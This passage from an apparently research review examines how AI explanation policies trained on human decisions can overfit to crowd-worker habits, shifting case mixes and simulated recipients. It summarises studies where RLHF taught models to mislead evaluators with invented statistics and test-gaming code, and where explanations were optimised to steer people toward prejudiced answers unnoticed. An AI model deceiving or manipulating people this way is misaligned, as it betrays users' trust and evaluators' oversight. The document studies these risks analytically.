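| Pretrial violation | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

People did worse than the AI alone on familiar cases, whatever help they received. On unfamiliar cases, the gap was generally smaller, and some groups in the pretrial task scored slightly above the AI, though not significantly.

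The acceptance rates changed differently on the two tasks. On the pretrial task, people agreed with fewer of the AI's wrong predictions when the defendants were young, but those who had seen explanations also agreed with fewer of its right ones. On the profession task, people agreed with more of the right predictions when the biographies were short, while their agreement with wrong ones mostly did not change significantly. A developer who had measured $a$ and $b$ on familiar cases could not have predicted both results.

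On the pretrial task, even people who never saw the AI's predictions agreed with fewer of the wrong ones for young defendants. These people could agree with the AI only by giving the same answer independently. At least part of the change must therefore come from the AI making mistakes that people are less inclined to make themselves, rather than from people noticing when a case was beyond the AI's ability.

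Liu and colleagues chose age and length ranges that would make the AI's accuracy fall sharply, so smaller shifts may have weaker effects. They also kept the possible answers equally common in familiar and unfamiliar cases. This isolates the effect of unfamiliar cases, but in practice the balance of answers often changes along with the cases.

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found, according to Liu and colleagues' summary, that people's trust in a model varies with both the accuracy they are told and the accuracy they observe. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin) reports that when people get little feedback, they rely on a model partly according to how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. Adding easy cases to a test could therefore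 make people accept more advice on the hard ones, even if the AI is no better at those.

A warning may help when cases are unfamiliar. In a user study of health apps, *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) found that people trusted a prediction less and were less willing to act on it when it came with a low confidence score, a sign that the data were unlike the training data. But more caution doesn't always lead to correct decisions, because some low-confidence predictions are right.

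More recent work on forecasting suggests that the effect of a new topic is hard to predict. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) combined human and AI predictions using weights fitted on some topics, then tested the combination on a topic left out of the fitting. On some topics, accuracy fell little or not at all. For questions about prices, weights fitted on other topics did better than weights fitted on price questions, perhaps because there was more data to fit them on. Nobody in this work read an explanation, but the results are another reason to measure recipients' decisions on a new mix of cases instead of calculating them from an old one.

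### Training on more than one mix

Tuning explanations to the mix of cases is legitimate when the developer knows what the mix will be and can expect it to last. If the AI will stay right 95% of the time, the persuasive policy's 95% accuracy is a real benefit, and the selective policy would be nearly 11 points less accurate. However, the people who receive the persuasive policy's explanations add nothing, since the AI alone would be just as accurate. Bansal and colleagues argue that a rational developer would deploy a human-AI team only if it adds something, though they note that law or ethics may require a person to make the final decision.

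If the mix is uncertain, varying it between training batches is not enough on its own. Accuracy is linear in $p$, so a policy that isn't told the mix gets the same average reward as it would on the average mix. Suppose the AI is right on 80% of items in half of the batches and 96% in the rest. The selective policy is more accurate in the 80% batches, at 82% against 80% for persuasion. But the AI is right on 88% of items on average, and at that rate persuasion is almost five points more accurate, so training still favors it.

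Varying the mix helps more if the policy's instructions indicate the current mix, for example by including the AI's recent accuracy. The policy can then learn to persuade when the AI is reliable and to encourage checking when it isn't. This sacrifices little when the mix is stable, though it requires more training decisions. But the accuracy estimate must be up to date, and recipients need time to get used to each mix. If the instructions list the AI's accuracy as 95% when it is really 60%, the policy's explanations will persuade people to accept a lot of wrong advice.

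The AI's confidence in each case could serve a similar purpose. In the review tasks that Bansal and colleagues set, the AI made seven of its eight mistakes on the half of the items where it was less confident, so it was right on 72% of that half and 96% of the other. With the acceptance rates from the earlier example, persuading people on the more confident half and using selective explanations on the rest would give 88.4% accuracy, compared with 84% for persuading them on every item and 82.6% for using selective explanations throughout.

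Bansal and colleagues tried something close to this with *adaptive* explanations, which supported only the AI's chosen answer when it was confident and also gave the case for the alternative when it was not. People agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but they were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. The researchers point out that people who reject doubtful advice still have to solve the problem themselves. The method also depends on the AI being less confident when it is likely to be wrong, which may not hold for unfamiliar cases.

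Developers can also report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, and for each correct answer. This doesn't change what the policy learns, so it loses no accuracy when the mix is stable. Anyone who knows their own mix can put the separate figures into the formula, as long as their cases and recipients are similar to those in the test. The main difficulty is finding enough mistakes. If the AI is 95% accurate, a developer needs about 800 ordinary items to get 40 with wrong advice. With the 20-point standard deviation across items assumed earlier, 40 items still leave a standard error of 3.2 points. Deliberately adding mistakes reduces the number of items needed, but recipients who receive feedback may then become more suspicious than they would be in normal use.

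A stricter remedy is to reward each policy for its accuracy on the worst mix. Because accuracy changes linearly with the mix, the worst mix is always at one end of the range the developer considers. If the AI's accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%, the score is the lower of $a$ and $b$, which is zero for the persuasive policy and 70% for the selective one. Applying the same rule to the two kinds of post in the HD-RL experiment gives HD-RL a score of 60.7% and the runner-up 48.2%, so HD-RL's lead grows from 8.6 points to 12.5.

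Rewarding the worst case over every possible mix can leave useful improvements unrewarded when some mixes will never occur. Raising the selective policy's acceptance of right advice from 85% to 95% would earn no extra reward, because the rejection rate for wrong advice would still be 70%. Yet it would add 9.5 percentage points to the accuracy of people whose AI is right 95% of the time. A narrower range of mixes reduces this problem, but the choice of range can determine which policy scores higher. If the developer expects the AI's accuracy to stay between 75% and 95%, the selective policy has the better worst case, at 81% against 75% for the persuasive policy. If the range is 85% to 95%, the persuasive policy does, at 85% against 83%.

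HD-RL's logarithmic reward favors caution here, just as it discouraged the crockery shortcut. Suppose the simulated recipient gives the correct decision a probability of 0.85 whenever the advice is right and 0.70 whenever it is wrong. Total persuasion earns a higher average reward only if the AI is right more than 97% of the time, instead of 82%. This protects recipients if the AI later becomes less reliable. But if the AI's accuracy stays at 95%, the logarithmic reward will favor the policy that makes recipients' decisions nearly 11 percentage points less accurate.

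## Exploiting the habits of one pool of people, and widening the pool

A developer can replace the test items and vary the AI's accuracy but still show every explanation to the same kind of reader. Many studies of AI advice recruit readers from websites that pay people for short tasks. If those workers skim, or believe whatever sounds confident, a reward for accurate decisions will favor explanations that suit those habits. The same explanations may not help a doctor or a moderator much.

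Shu and colleagues tested HD-RL only on the population that had supplied its training decisions, so we can't tell from their result how much this matters. The evidence below comes from studies of online workers and from two related experiments, one that optimized explanations against a model of people's decisions and one that trained language models on approval.

### Why paid readers hurry and defer

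Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) is a marketplace where people do small online tasks for small payments. *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers* (Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues, 2015) pooled data from seven laboratories and found that the median session paid $0.35 and took 4.4 minutes. Finishing such a session in three minutes raises a worker's hourly pay from about $4.80 to $7. An explanation that makes its point in the first line suits a worker who wants to finish quickly better than one that requires comparing ingredients.

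Researchers often add a bonus for accuracy, but the bonus can itself create habits. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, paid $1.20 for 15 cases and another $1 to anyone who got more than 85% right (at least 13). In one of their tasks the AI was right 86% of the time, so a person who simply copied it had about a 65% chance of the bonus, which rewarded deferring to the AI. In another task the AI was right 62% of the time, and copying it gave about a 4% chance of the bonus. Careful work that raised accuracy to 70% would lift that chance only to 13%, so people had little reason to try.

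Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked students to judge computer programs and paid them according to their accuracy and stated confidence. A verdict given with full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong. At 75% confidence the payments were $4 and $2, and "unsure" earned $2. A student with an even chance of being right could therefore expect $5 from claiming certainty, $3 from claiming 75% confidence and $2 from answering "unsure". The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against reading the confidence levels as probabilities. A reward based on such answers would depend on the judgments of people who could expect to earn less by admitting doubt.

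Readers also respond to style. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers when the answers are assertive, flattering or long. If confident wording gets a higher reward from this pool on cases where the policy is usually right, training will produce more of it, even if the policy starts without any prior information about these preferences.

### The same few thousand people

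A laboratory could reach far fewer workers than the 500,000 Amazon advertised. Stewart and colleagues estimated the number with capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish. If a researcher marks and releases 100 fish, and a tenth of the next catch has marks, the lake holds about 1,000. Stewart and colleagues used workers' account numbers as the marks. They estimated from 114,460 sessions by 33,408 people between January 2012 and March 2015 that the average laboratory was drawing on about 7,300 workers at any one time. New workers replaced half of them about every seven months.

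About 36% of these workers took part in studies by more than one of the seven laboratories. In one laboratory, only 27% of sessions came from people who took part there just once.

HD-RL's training data came from 2,452 volunteers on a different kind of site. On MTurk as it was then, that many people would have been a third of the reachable pool. If a developer drew a random sample from that pool for the final test right after training, about a third of the sample would already have judged explanations for the training data. Waiting seven months would reduce the share to about 17%. Both figures are probably too low, because people who take part once are more likely than others to take part again.

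Experience changes how people answer. In *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes* (2015), people completed the same 12 experimental tasks twice, a few days to a month apart. The effects were markedly smaller the second time, especially among people the researchers had moved to a different condition. A worker who judges plates with one policy's explanations and later with another's may carry over what they learned, which would make the two policies look more alike than they would to newcomers.

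People who judge many hints can also learn what a policy's favorite words signal. After 200 hints, a worker may have noticed that "balanced" usually accompanies AI-written posts and "loose" usually accompanies human-written ones. The policy then earns its reward with one word, which tells a newcomer much less. This is *co-adaptation*, in which an explainer and its recipient settle on signals that work only between them. Most of HD-RL's volunteers probably judged too few posts for this to happen.

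### Workers who ask a chatbot

Some decisions in a paid pool may not come from people. Around June 1, 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had MTurk workers summarize medical abstracts. Using a classifier trained on older human summaries and on ChatGPT's, they estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the 46 new summaries. The sample was tiny, but in a larger study a month later, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated a similar share, about a third, among 168 workers on Prolific, a platform built for research.

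The second study also tried to prevent language model use, with 720 more workers. Telling them not to use language models, and showing the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy it, cut the estimated share from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking workers afterwards was a poor check, because only 11 of the 31 identified by the most reliable signs, such as an impossibly short working time, admitted using a language model.

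These were writing tasks, where a chatbot saves several minutes. Clicking "human" or "AI" takes a second, so a recipient has less to gain from help unless the case is long or the bonus is generous. But the figures are three years old. Veselovsky and colleagues noted even then that new tools could read images and answer without any copying, and AI agents that operate a web browser can now click through a simple study on their own. The 2023 shares are only a starting point for estimating today's, and the true share for decision tasks could be lower or much higher.

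Suppose language models supply 30% of a pool's decisions. An explanation that raises their accuracy by 20 points and lowers people's by 5 will raise the score by

$$0.3\times 20-0.7\times 5=2.5\ \text{points}.$$

Dense lists of textual features might have this effect, since a model reads all of them and a person stops reading after a few. The machine-written summaries were also more alike than the human ones, scoring 45.6% on a measure of similarity against 27.1%. If machine decisions are similarly uniform, they will keep rewarding the same wording, and a policy may learn from them faster than their share of the pool would suggest.

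In the HD-RL experiment, training entirely on Qwen's decisions instead of people's lowered recipients' accuracy by more than eight points. The loss would presumably be smaller for a pool that is one-third machine.

### Steering people without informing them

Li and Yin set out to learn how people respond to explanations and use this to influence their decisions. Their participants all came from Prolific. Each was given an AI's recommendations and judged either whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was politically biased, or whether a text was toxic. The explanations listed scores for how much each feature, such as education or age, supposedly pushed the AI towards its recommendation. The scores came from two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, and for some participants the researchers randomly deleted or exaggerated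 a few of them.

Between 42 and 80 people made decisions for each task. The researchers used these decisions to fit a small neural network that predicts a person's answer from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. It correctly predicted 65% to 79% of the decisions that were not used to fit it.

They then worked backwards from the answer they wanted. For a case $x$ with recommendation $y^m$ (coded as 1 or $-1$) and target answer $\hat y$, they looked for scores $e'$ that solve

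$$\min_{e'}\;-\log \hat P\big(\hat y\mid x,y^m,e'\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i e'_i\Big)=y^m,$$

where $\hat P$ is the neural network's prediction of how people will answer. The search began with a random score between $-1$ and 1 for every feature. It then nudged the scores up to 100 times in whatever direction made the target answer more likely, and the researchers averaged five such runs. The condition on the right keeps the explanation consistent with the recommendation on balance. The search never consulted the AI that the scores claimed to explain.

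In one version the targets were deliberately prejudiced, with "will reoffend" for every Black defendant and "will not reoffend" for every white defendant, and "over $50,000" for every man and "under $50,000" for every woman. In the other version the target was a statistical combination of the AI's prediction and people's unaided judgment, which was generally more accurate than either alone. Altogether, 1,189 people judged cases with one of the two kinds of optimized scores or with ordinary LIME or SHAP scores.

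| Task | People behind the behavior model | Model's accuracy | Prejudiced targets | Helpful targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 78 | 74% | Less fair ($p<0.05$) | More accurate |
| Reoffending | 80 | 79% | Less fair ($p<0.05$) | More accurate |
| Biased text | 72 | 65% | Less fair ($p<0.01$) | More accurate |
| Toxic text | 42 | 76% | Marginal ($p<0.1$) | No clear difference |

"Less fair" means a wider gap between the two groups' rates of one kind of error. The error was false alarms for income and reoffending, such as predicting a new crime that never happened, and misses for biased text. With two measures for each of four tasks, one odd result could be luck, but three clear ones are hard to attribute to luck. In the toxicity task, people were already more than 80% accurate with ordinary explanations, so helpful scores had little room to improve accuracy.

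Participants rated the optimized and ordinary explanations similarly for transparency, usefulness, trust and three other qualities, with no significant differences. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong. That is a fair reading, but the evidence is indirect. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, so they had nothing to compare it with, and some could have had doubts and still given similar ratings.

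The helpful version is more troubling for a decision-accuracy reward. Its explanations would have been rewarded because they made people more accurate, yet the scores were not a reliable guide to how the AI had reached its recommendation. The combined prediction already contained the better answer, and the scores steered people toward it by exploiting whatever this pool responds to. Showing people the combined prediction directly might have worked as well, but no group saw it. The prejudiced version used the same search and the same model of people, with only the target changed.

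A decision-accuracy reward always targets the correct answer, so it would not directly reinforce prejudice. But a trained policy has to guess that answer. If its guesses are systematically wrong about some group, the same techniques will lead recipients to accept them.

In this experiment, data from a few dozen Prolific workers were enough to steer several hundred others. The exploited habits were therefore common among Prolific workers, and testing on new Prolific workers would have confirmed the gain. It is unknown whether the scores would have influenced people outside Prolific.

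### Training on the approval of hurried evaluators

Li and Yin adjusted explanations one case at a time, whereas Wen and colleagues trained the language model itself using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a model on people's judgments. They rewarded the model for people's approval, or for an automatic stand-in for it.

In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The researchers tried two reward models, one that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments and one fitted to visitors' preferences on Chatbot Arena. In the other task, a model wrote computer programs. In a pilot study, evaluators typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise.

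Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. They saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Correctness hardly changed after training, but approval rose.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, imitated judgments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
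| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, and their made-up evidence, including statistics, became more convincing. Their programs became harder to read and better at passing the kind of test evaluators write. One wrong program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own. The training reward for programs copied a known habit of evaluators, and training produced programs suited to that habit.

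Rewarding decision accuracy would not have produced the same result. The freelancers had to decide which of two answers was right, so their error rate also measures decision accuracy. With the first reward in the table, it implies that accuracy fell from 57.1% to 41.5%. A developer who rewarded accurate decisions would have scored the trained model below the untrained one and discarded it. The question-answering models were also right only about half the time, and the earlier formula shows that at that rate, making people more compliant does not increase the reward.

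The skill of persuasion does carry over. A policy that is usually right earns more reward when people follow its advice, so inventing statistics to persuade them would raise its reward.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness alone, and these models got more answers right and misled people much less often. When answering questions, however, they gave unconvincing arguments that tended to leave evaluators unsure. Similarly, the version of HD-RL's model that learned only from its own verdicts performed poorly.

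A later critique weakens the question-answering results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never saw the passages. When a model can't find the right answer and its judge can't check it, training can only improve how the answer sounds. When Chandna and colleagues used the full passages and a newer model with a longer memory, training with the Chatbot Arena reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

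They re-ran only that one setting, did not repeat the human study, and do not dispute the general danger. By their account, the original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators don't see everything either. The programming result has a milder version of the problem, because the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

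The critique suggests that under decision rewards, persuasion becomes the easiest way for a policy to score when it can't work out the answer. A decision-accuracy reward uses known answers, so it can't be as blind as those reward models were. But a policy given only a blurred photograph of a meal is in much the same position as a model given only a tenth of a story.

### A gain in one pool and a loss in another

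Suppose 80% of a test pool reads in a hurry and 20% reads carefully. Without an explanation, hurried readers are right 55% of the time and careful readers 80%. A new policy starts every explanation with a confident one-line cue. Hurried readers follow the cue instead of guessing, and their accuracy rises by 10 points. Careful readers also follow it, sometimes against their better judgment, and their accuracy falls by 10 points.

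| Readers | Without the cue | With the cue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 55% | 65% | +10 |
| Careful | 80% | 70% | −10 |
| Test pool (80% hurried) | 60% | 66% | +6 |
| Later readers (70% careful) | 72.5% | 68.5% | −4 |

The developer sees a gain of six points, but later readers lose four, even though the items are the same and every number in the test was accurate. The cue raises the average in any pool where most readers are hurried.

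Testing on held-out people catches a policy that has fitted the quirks of a few individuals. But the held-out people need to come from a different source, because a second sample from the same source will also be 80% hurried, and the six points will reappear.

### Recruiting somewhere else

A second platform is the cheapest way to find other people. Platforms differ, and in the summarizing studies 89% of the MTurk summaries involved pasted text, against 53% of those from Prolific. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, gave workers on MTurk, Prolific and Connect pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk", as a simple way to demonstrate the poor quality of MTurk data. A developer who compares platforms will need checks like this one, since a policy might do worse on the second platform only because people there click at random.

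Workers on two paid platforms may still share the habits that matter most, since both platforms pay by the task. Volunteers like those in HD-RL have no financial reason to rush, although they may care less about the result. A class of students or the staff of a clinic would differ even more from paid workers.

Limiting how often each person can take part deals with regulars who have learned a policy's shorthand, but it uses up the pool. If each round of data collection needs 2,452 new people, as HD-RL's did, three rounds exhaust a pool of 7,300. Stewart and colleagues estimated that about 1,900 newcomers arrived each quarter, which isn't enough for a fourth round. In their data, higher pay didn't enlarge the pool, but posting bigger batches of work did.

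Other researchers draw on the same people. Stewart, Chandler and Paolacci warn in *Crowdsourcing Samples in Cognitive Science* of a possible tragedy of the commons, in which each laboratory's studies make participants less useful to the rest. A cap within one laboratory does not address this. Meyers, Walker and colleagues (2020) say in *Reducing the number of non-naïve participants in Mechanical Turk samples* that the usual ways of avoiding experienced participants take time and money and have mixed success.

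Domain experts are the right recipients if experts will use the system. A dietitian may ignore a cue about sheen and want to know the weight of the cheese. Experts are expensive, and a developer can't reliably find them by asking online workers about their jobs. *Character Misrepresentation by Amazon Turk Workers* describes respondents who claim an identity or experience they don't have to qualify for a paid study. Checking credentials solves this but shrinks the pool. A reasonable compromise is to train on ordinary workers and keep a few dozen verified experts for the final test. Even if they are too few to train on, they can still reveal a drop in performance.

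Removing unreliable people from a pool can also narrow it. Wen and colleagues began with 45 freelancers for the question task and dropped 10 whose accuracy was very low, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model's arguments. That makes sense when the aim is to measure how far a model can mislead careful people. But a developer who did the same would remove the readers a persuasive policy harms most when it is wrong, and some of the system's later users will read the same way.

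### Reporting and rewarding by group

Reporting results separately for hurried and careful readers would expose the problem in the example without recruiting anyone new. Other developers could also reweight those results to match their own readers, as they can for the mix of cases. The grouping should be based on something measured before the explanations appear, such as reading time on a few practice items, because an explanation can make people read faster.

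Small groups make this difficult. A pool of 25 contains five careful readers. With 40 items and the variances assumed earlier, the measured change for those five would have a standard error of more than five points, even if all careful readers responded alike. A test would miss a true loss of 10 points about half the time. The developer would do better to recruit equal numbers of each group and reweight the results than to sample the pool in its existing proportions.

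Rewarding a policy for its results with the worst-off group goes further, but the outcome depends on what "worst-off" means. If it means the group with the lowest accuracy, using the cue earns a higher reward, because the lowest accuracy rises from 55%, among hurried readers, to 65%. If it means the group whose accuracy falls, using the cue earns a lower reward, because careful readers drop by 10 points. The first rule protects people who struggle, and the second ensures that no group does worse than it would have without the explanation. A developer has to choose between them, and the data can't determine which to choose.

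Both rules, like a reward for the worst mix of cases, give no credit for some real improvements, such as an explanation that helps careful readers by 15 points and makes no difference to hurried ones.

Widening the pool has a similar drawback, because training on everyone favors explanations that everyone can tolerate, while a nurse and a patient might each do better with a different one. A policy that is given information about the reader can avoid this compromise. In the example, showing the cue only to hurried readers would give 68% accuracy in the test pool and 75.5% among later readers, better than either policy alone. This requires a way to identify hurried readers when the explanation is shown, and enough training decisions from each kind of reader.

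### Weaknesses that everyone shares

Changing the recruits does not remove a habit that all of them share. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training the model raised the error rates of 71% to 90% of the individual evaluators, depending on the task and reward. The question-answering rewards were based on the approval of people other than these evaluators, some of whom had worked without a time limit. The students who evaluated programs had relevant experience, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests for them, but they still made more mistakes. Comparing these groups would have shown approval rising in all of them.

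Some weaknesses that evaluators share come from their working conditions rather than from the people themselves. The passages in the question task ran to about 5,000 tokens, which most readers need around fifteen minutes to read, but the evaluators had three minutes. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. For a task like this, a developer might learn more by giving the existing pool more time than by recruiting a new pool under the same time limit. Judging 250 questions from two models would then take 125 hours at fifteen minutes each, up from 25 hours at three minutes each. A reward based on unhurried reading may also favor explanations that people in a hurry never finish.

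## Overfitting to a simulated recipient, and varying the simulators

A developer who trains against a simulated recipient has, in effect, a pool of one recipient. The simulator gives the same prediction for the same explanation every time, so the policy can exploit its mistakes for as long as training lasts, whereas a paid worker eventually gets bored, learns something or leaves. Queries also cost very little. Three passes through HD-RL's training texts, with eight explanations per text, would take about 27,000 predictions, more than all the decisions its volunteers made in four months.

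A simulated recipient's accuracy is also measured before training, and may not hold once training changes the explanations. HD-RL's simulated recipient correctly predicted 71.0% of decisions on new texts, against an estimated ceiling of 72.9%, but all those decisions followed explanations by language models other than Qwen. During training it scored Qwen's explanations, which could become unlike any the volunteers had read. Shu and colleagues kept the simulated recipient frozen throughout, so training could not correct its errors.

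HD-RL is the only experiment below that trained explanations on human decisions. The others trained language models on a learned reward, had neural networks play communication games, or used one model to predict another's behavior.

### How the true score rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured what happens when training optimizes a learned reward too far. Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, fitted smaller reward models to these labels, and trained language models from the GPT-3 series to score well on the smaller reward models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising.

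For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the same divergence that HD-RL penalizes. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, for example, the gain in gold score peaks at 1.8 when $d$ is about 4.5 and falls back to zero when $d$ reaches about 12. In the formula, the value of $d$ at which the gain returns to zero is about 2.7 times the value at the peak, whatever the coefficients.

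The researchers also tried *best-of-n* selection, which uses the reward model to pick the best of $n$ answers without retraining the language model. The formula for this method is $d(\alpha-\beta d)$. They chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models softened the decline. Using four times as many labels also helped a lot, but training on the same labels four times did not.

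Random error explains part of the shortfall. Suppose eight explanations of a post differ in their true effect with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the simulated recipient's errors have the same standard deviation. The explanation with the highest predicted accuracy will look about 10 points better than average but will really be only about 5 points better. More optimization still does no harm in this case.

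The researchers therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because training had produced answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. Similarly, a simulated recipient might learn from mild hints that suggestive wording helps people, and then give its highest scores to hints so loaded that people would distrust them.

A KL penalty like HD-RL's may not change this much. In the 2022 experiments, it worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at any given KL distance. Lambert writes in *Over Optimization*, however, that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given distance. The 2022 researchers warn that their result may depend heavily on training settings, so different settings could explain the disagreement. Lambert also reports that over-optimization persists in newer methods that train directly on preferences without a separate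 reward model.

The coefficients from 2022 can't be applied to Qwen 3.6, but the shape of the curve is a reason to ask whether people in HD-RL might have done better with a version from earlier in training. The final experiment tested one finished policy, so its 63.7% is a single point on a curve nobody has measured. Comparing versions would mean testing several of them on people, and with 230 people per version, as in HD-RL, each estimate would still be uncertain by about three percentage points either way.

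### When the listener learns too

A frozen simulated recipient can't adapt to the policy. If a developer instead keeps training the recipient on the policy's latest explanations and the correct answers, the recipient and the policy may settle on a private code. Researchers have studied this in *Lewis games*, where a speaker sees an object and sends a message, and a listener tries to identify the object from the message alone. Both earn a reward when the listener succeeds.

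Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, proved that the loss in such a game splits into two parts. If $X$ is the object, $M$ the message, $\rho$ the listener's beliefs and $\rho^*$ the beliefs of an ideal listener who knows exactly how the speaker uses each message, then

$$L=\underbrace{H(X\mid M)}_{\text{information}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{m}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho^*(\cdot\mid m)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot\mid m)\big)}_{\text{co-adaptation}}.$$

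The *information loss* is the uncertainty that remains even for the ideal listener. The *co-adaptation loss* is the additional loss caused by the real listener's misunderstandings, and either side can reduce it by adapting to the other.

Suppose a policy puts the word "balanced" in its hints for 90% of AI-written posts and 10% of human-written ones, with equally many of each. An ideal reader who saw only the hint would be 90% sure of the author, and the information loss would be about 0.33. A newcomer who is only 60% sure has an additional co-adaptation loss of 0.23. After enough feedback, the newcomer becomes 90% sure and the co-adaptation loss disappears, although the policy's hints haven't changed. HD-RL's reward contains the logarithm of $q$, so it would improve by the same 0.23.

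In the main experiment, each object had six attributes with ten possible values each, which makes a million possible objects. The networks trained on 4,000 of them and could send messages of up to ten symbols. With the usual method, in which both networks learn continuously, the messages became almost unambiguous for both training objects and new ones. But the co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects and rose on new ones, because the networks had adapted to each other only on the objects used in training.

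To measure how well each speaker's language worked for other listeners, Rita and colleagues trained a new listener on the speaker's messages about the training objects and tested it on unseen ones. The new listener got 58% of the attributes right when the speaker had learned with a continuously trained listener. The new listener got 95% right when the speaker had learned with a listener that was reset after every change to the speaker and retrained only until its performance on separate validation objects stopped improving.

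Resets take a lot of computation, so they also tried ordinary ways of limiting what the listener learns. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised the score to 64%. Weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, raised it to 72%, and adding one change to the listener's design raised it to 87%. Similar restrictions on the speaker helped less.

The remedy mattered most when there were few training items. In a related game with photographs of faces, resets and early stopping raised accuracy from 94% to 97% with the full training set, but from 39% to 69% with a hundredth of it. Explanation tests usually have few items too. But these networks developed their codes from scratch, while an explanation policy starts with fluent English that people already understand.

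### Fluent English can still become a code

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tested this with English and human listeners. A speaker saw two similar cartoon scenes and described one of them, and a listener had to pick the right scene. A speaker that invented its own code while learning with a listener reached 98% accuracy with that listener, but people reading its messages scored 50%, which is chance.

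Other speakers began as image-captioning models, and using accurate English did not fully prevent them from overfitting to their simulated listeners. In one version, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target scene. When training changed only how it chose, its simulated listener picked the right scene 88% of the time and people picked it 92% of the time. When training also changed how both networks processed the images, the simulated listener's accuracy rose to 96% while people's fell to 88%.

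In one case, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. People had to guess which scene the speaker meant, but the listener could identify it. Perhaps the hat was yellow in only one scene, or one image was a little darker. Similarly, "Look for conversational hedging" can be true of a post and still work mainly as a signal that a person wrote it.

Lazaridou and colleagues also trained a listener on human captions and then froze it. At first they used it only to test speakers that had learned with other listeners. Later they retrained four of the speakers with it as the reward, much as HD-RL used its simulated recipient. Two of these speakers were *rerankers*, which choose among 20 captions from an unchanged captioning model. The other two could rewrite the captions themselves.

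| Speaker | Fixed listener used as test | People | Fixed listener used as reward | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the reward | 77% | 69% | 81% | 75% |
| Trained on reward and captions together | 71% | 71% | 80% | 68% |
| Product-of-experts reranker | 81% | 81% | 93% | 86% |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 84% | 86% | 88% | 87% |

The fixed listener predicted people's accuracy fairly well when used as a test, overestimating it by 1.5 points on average, but it overestimated by 6.5 points when used as a reward. The listener had not changed, but the speakers had learned what it responded to. A developer who relied on it would also have rated the product-of-experts reranker five points above the other, although people did about equally well with either.

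The noisy-channel reranker may have held up better because it also scored how likely each caption was as an ordinary description of the scene. The other reranker in the table had no such term, and a reranker of the same design sometimes misused words in the earlier comparison, such as "tree" for the ground. The evidence for this explanation is weak, since only one speaker showed almost no gap. Each human figure in the first comparison comes from 400 judgments, so its standard error is about two points.

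### How much people learn from feedback

People, too, can learn a speaker's code. Lazaridou and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing descriptions from several speakers in each session, so that nobody could get used to one. In HD-RL's final experiment, each person saw explanations from a single policy. If the website told them the correct answer after each decision, as it had told the earlier volunteers, they could have learned what the words the policy used most meant.

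Participants had little time to learn from practice. The average person judged about 11 posts, and at the slow rate of improvement described earlier, practice would raise accuracy by about one percentage point, averaged over a session. That rate is for all four groups combined. About a third of the participants were in the HD-RL group, so if only they improved, practice could have raised their accuracy by three or four points. HD-RL led by more than eight points, so this kind of learning probably can't explain most of its lead.

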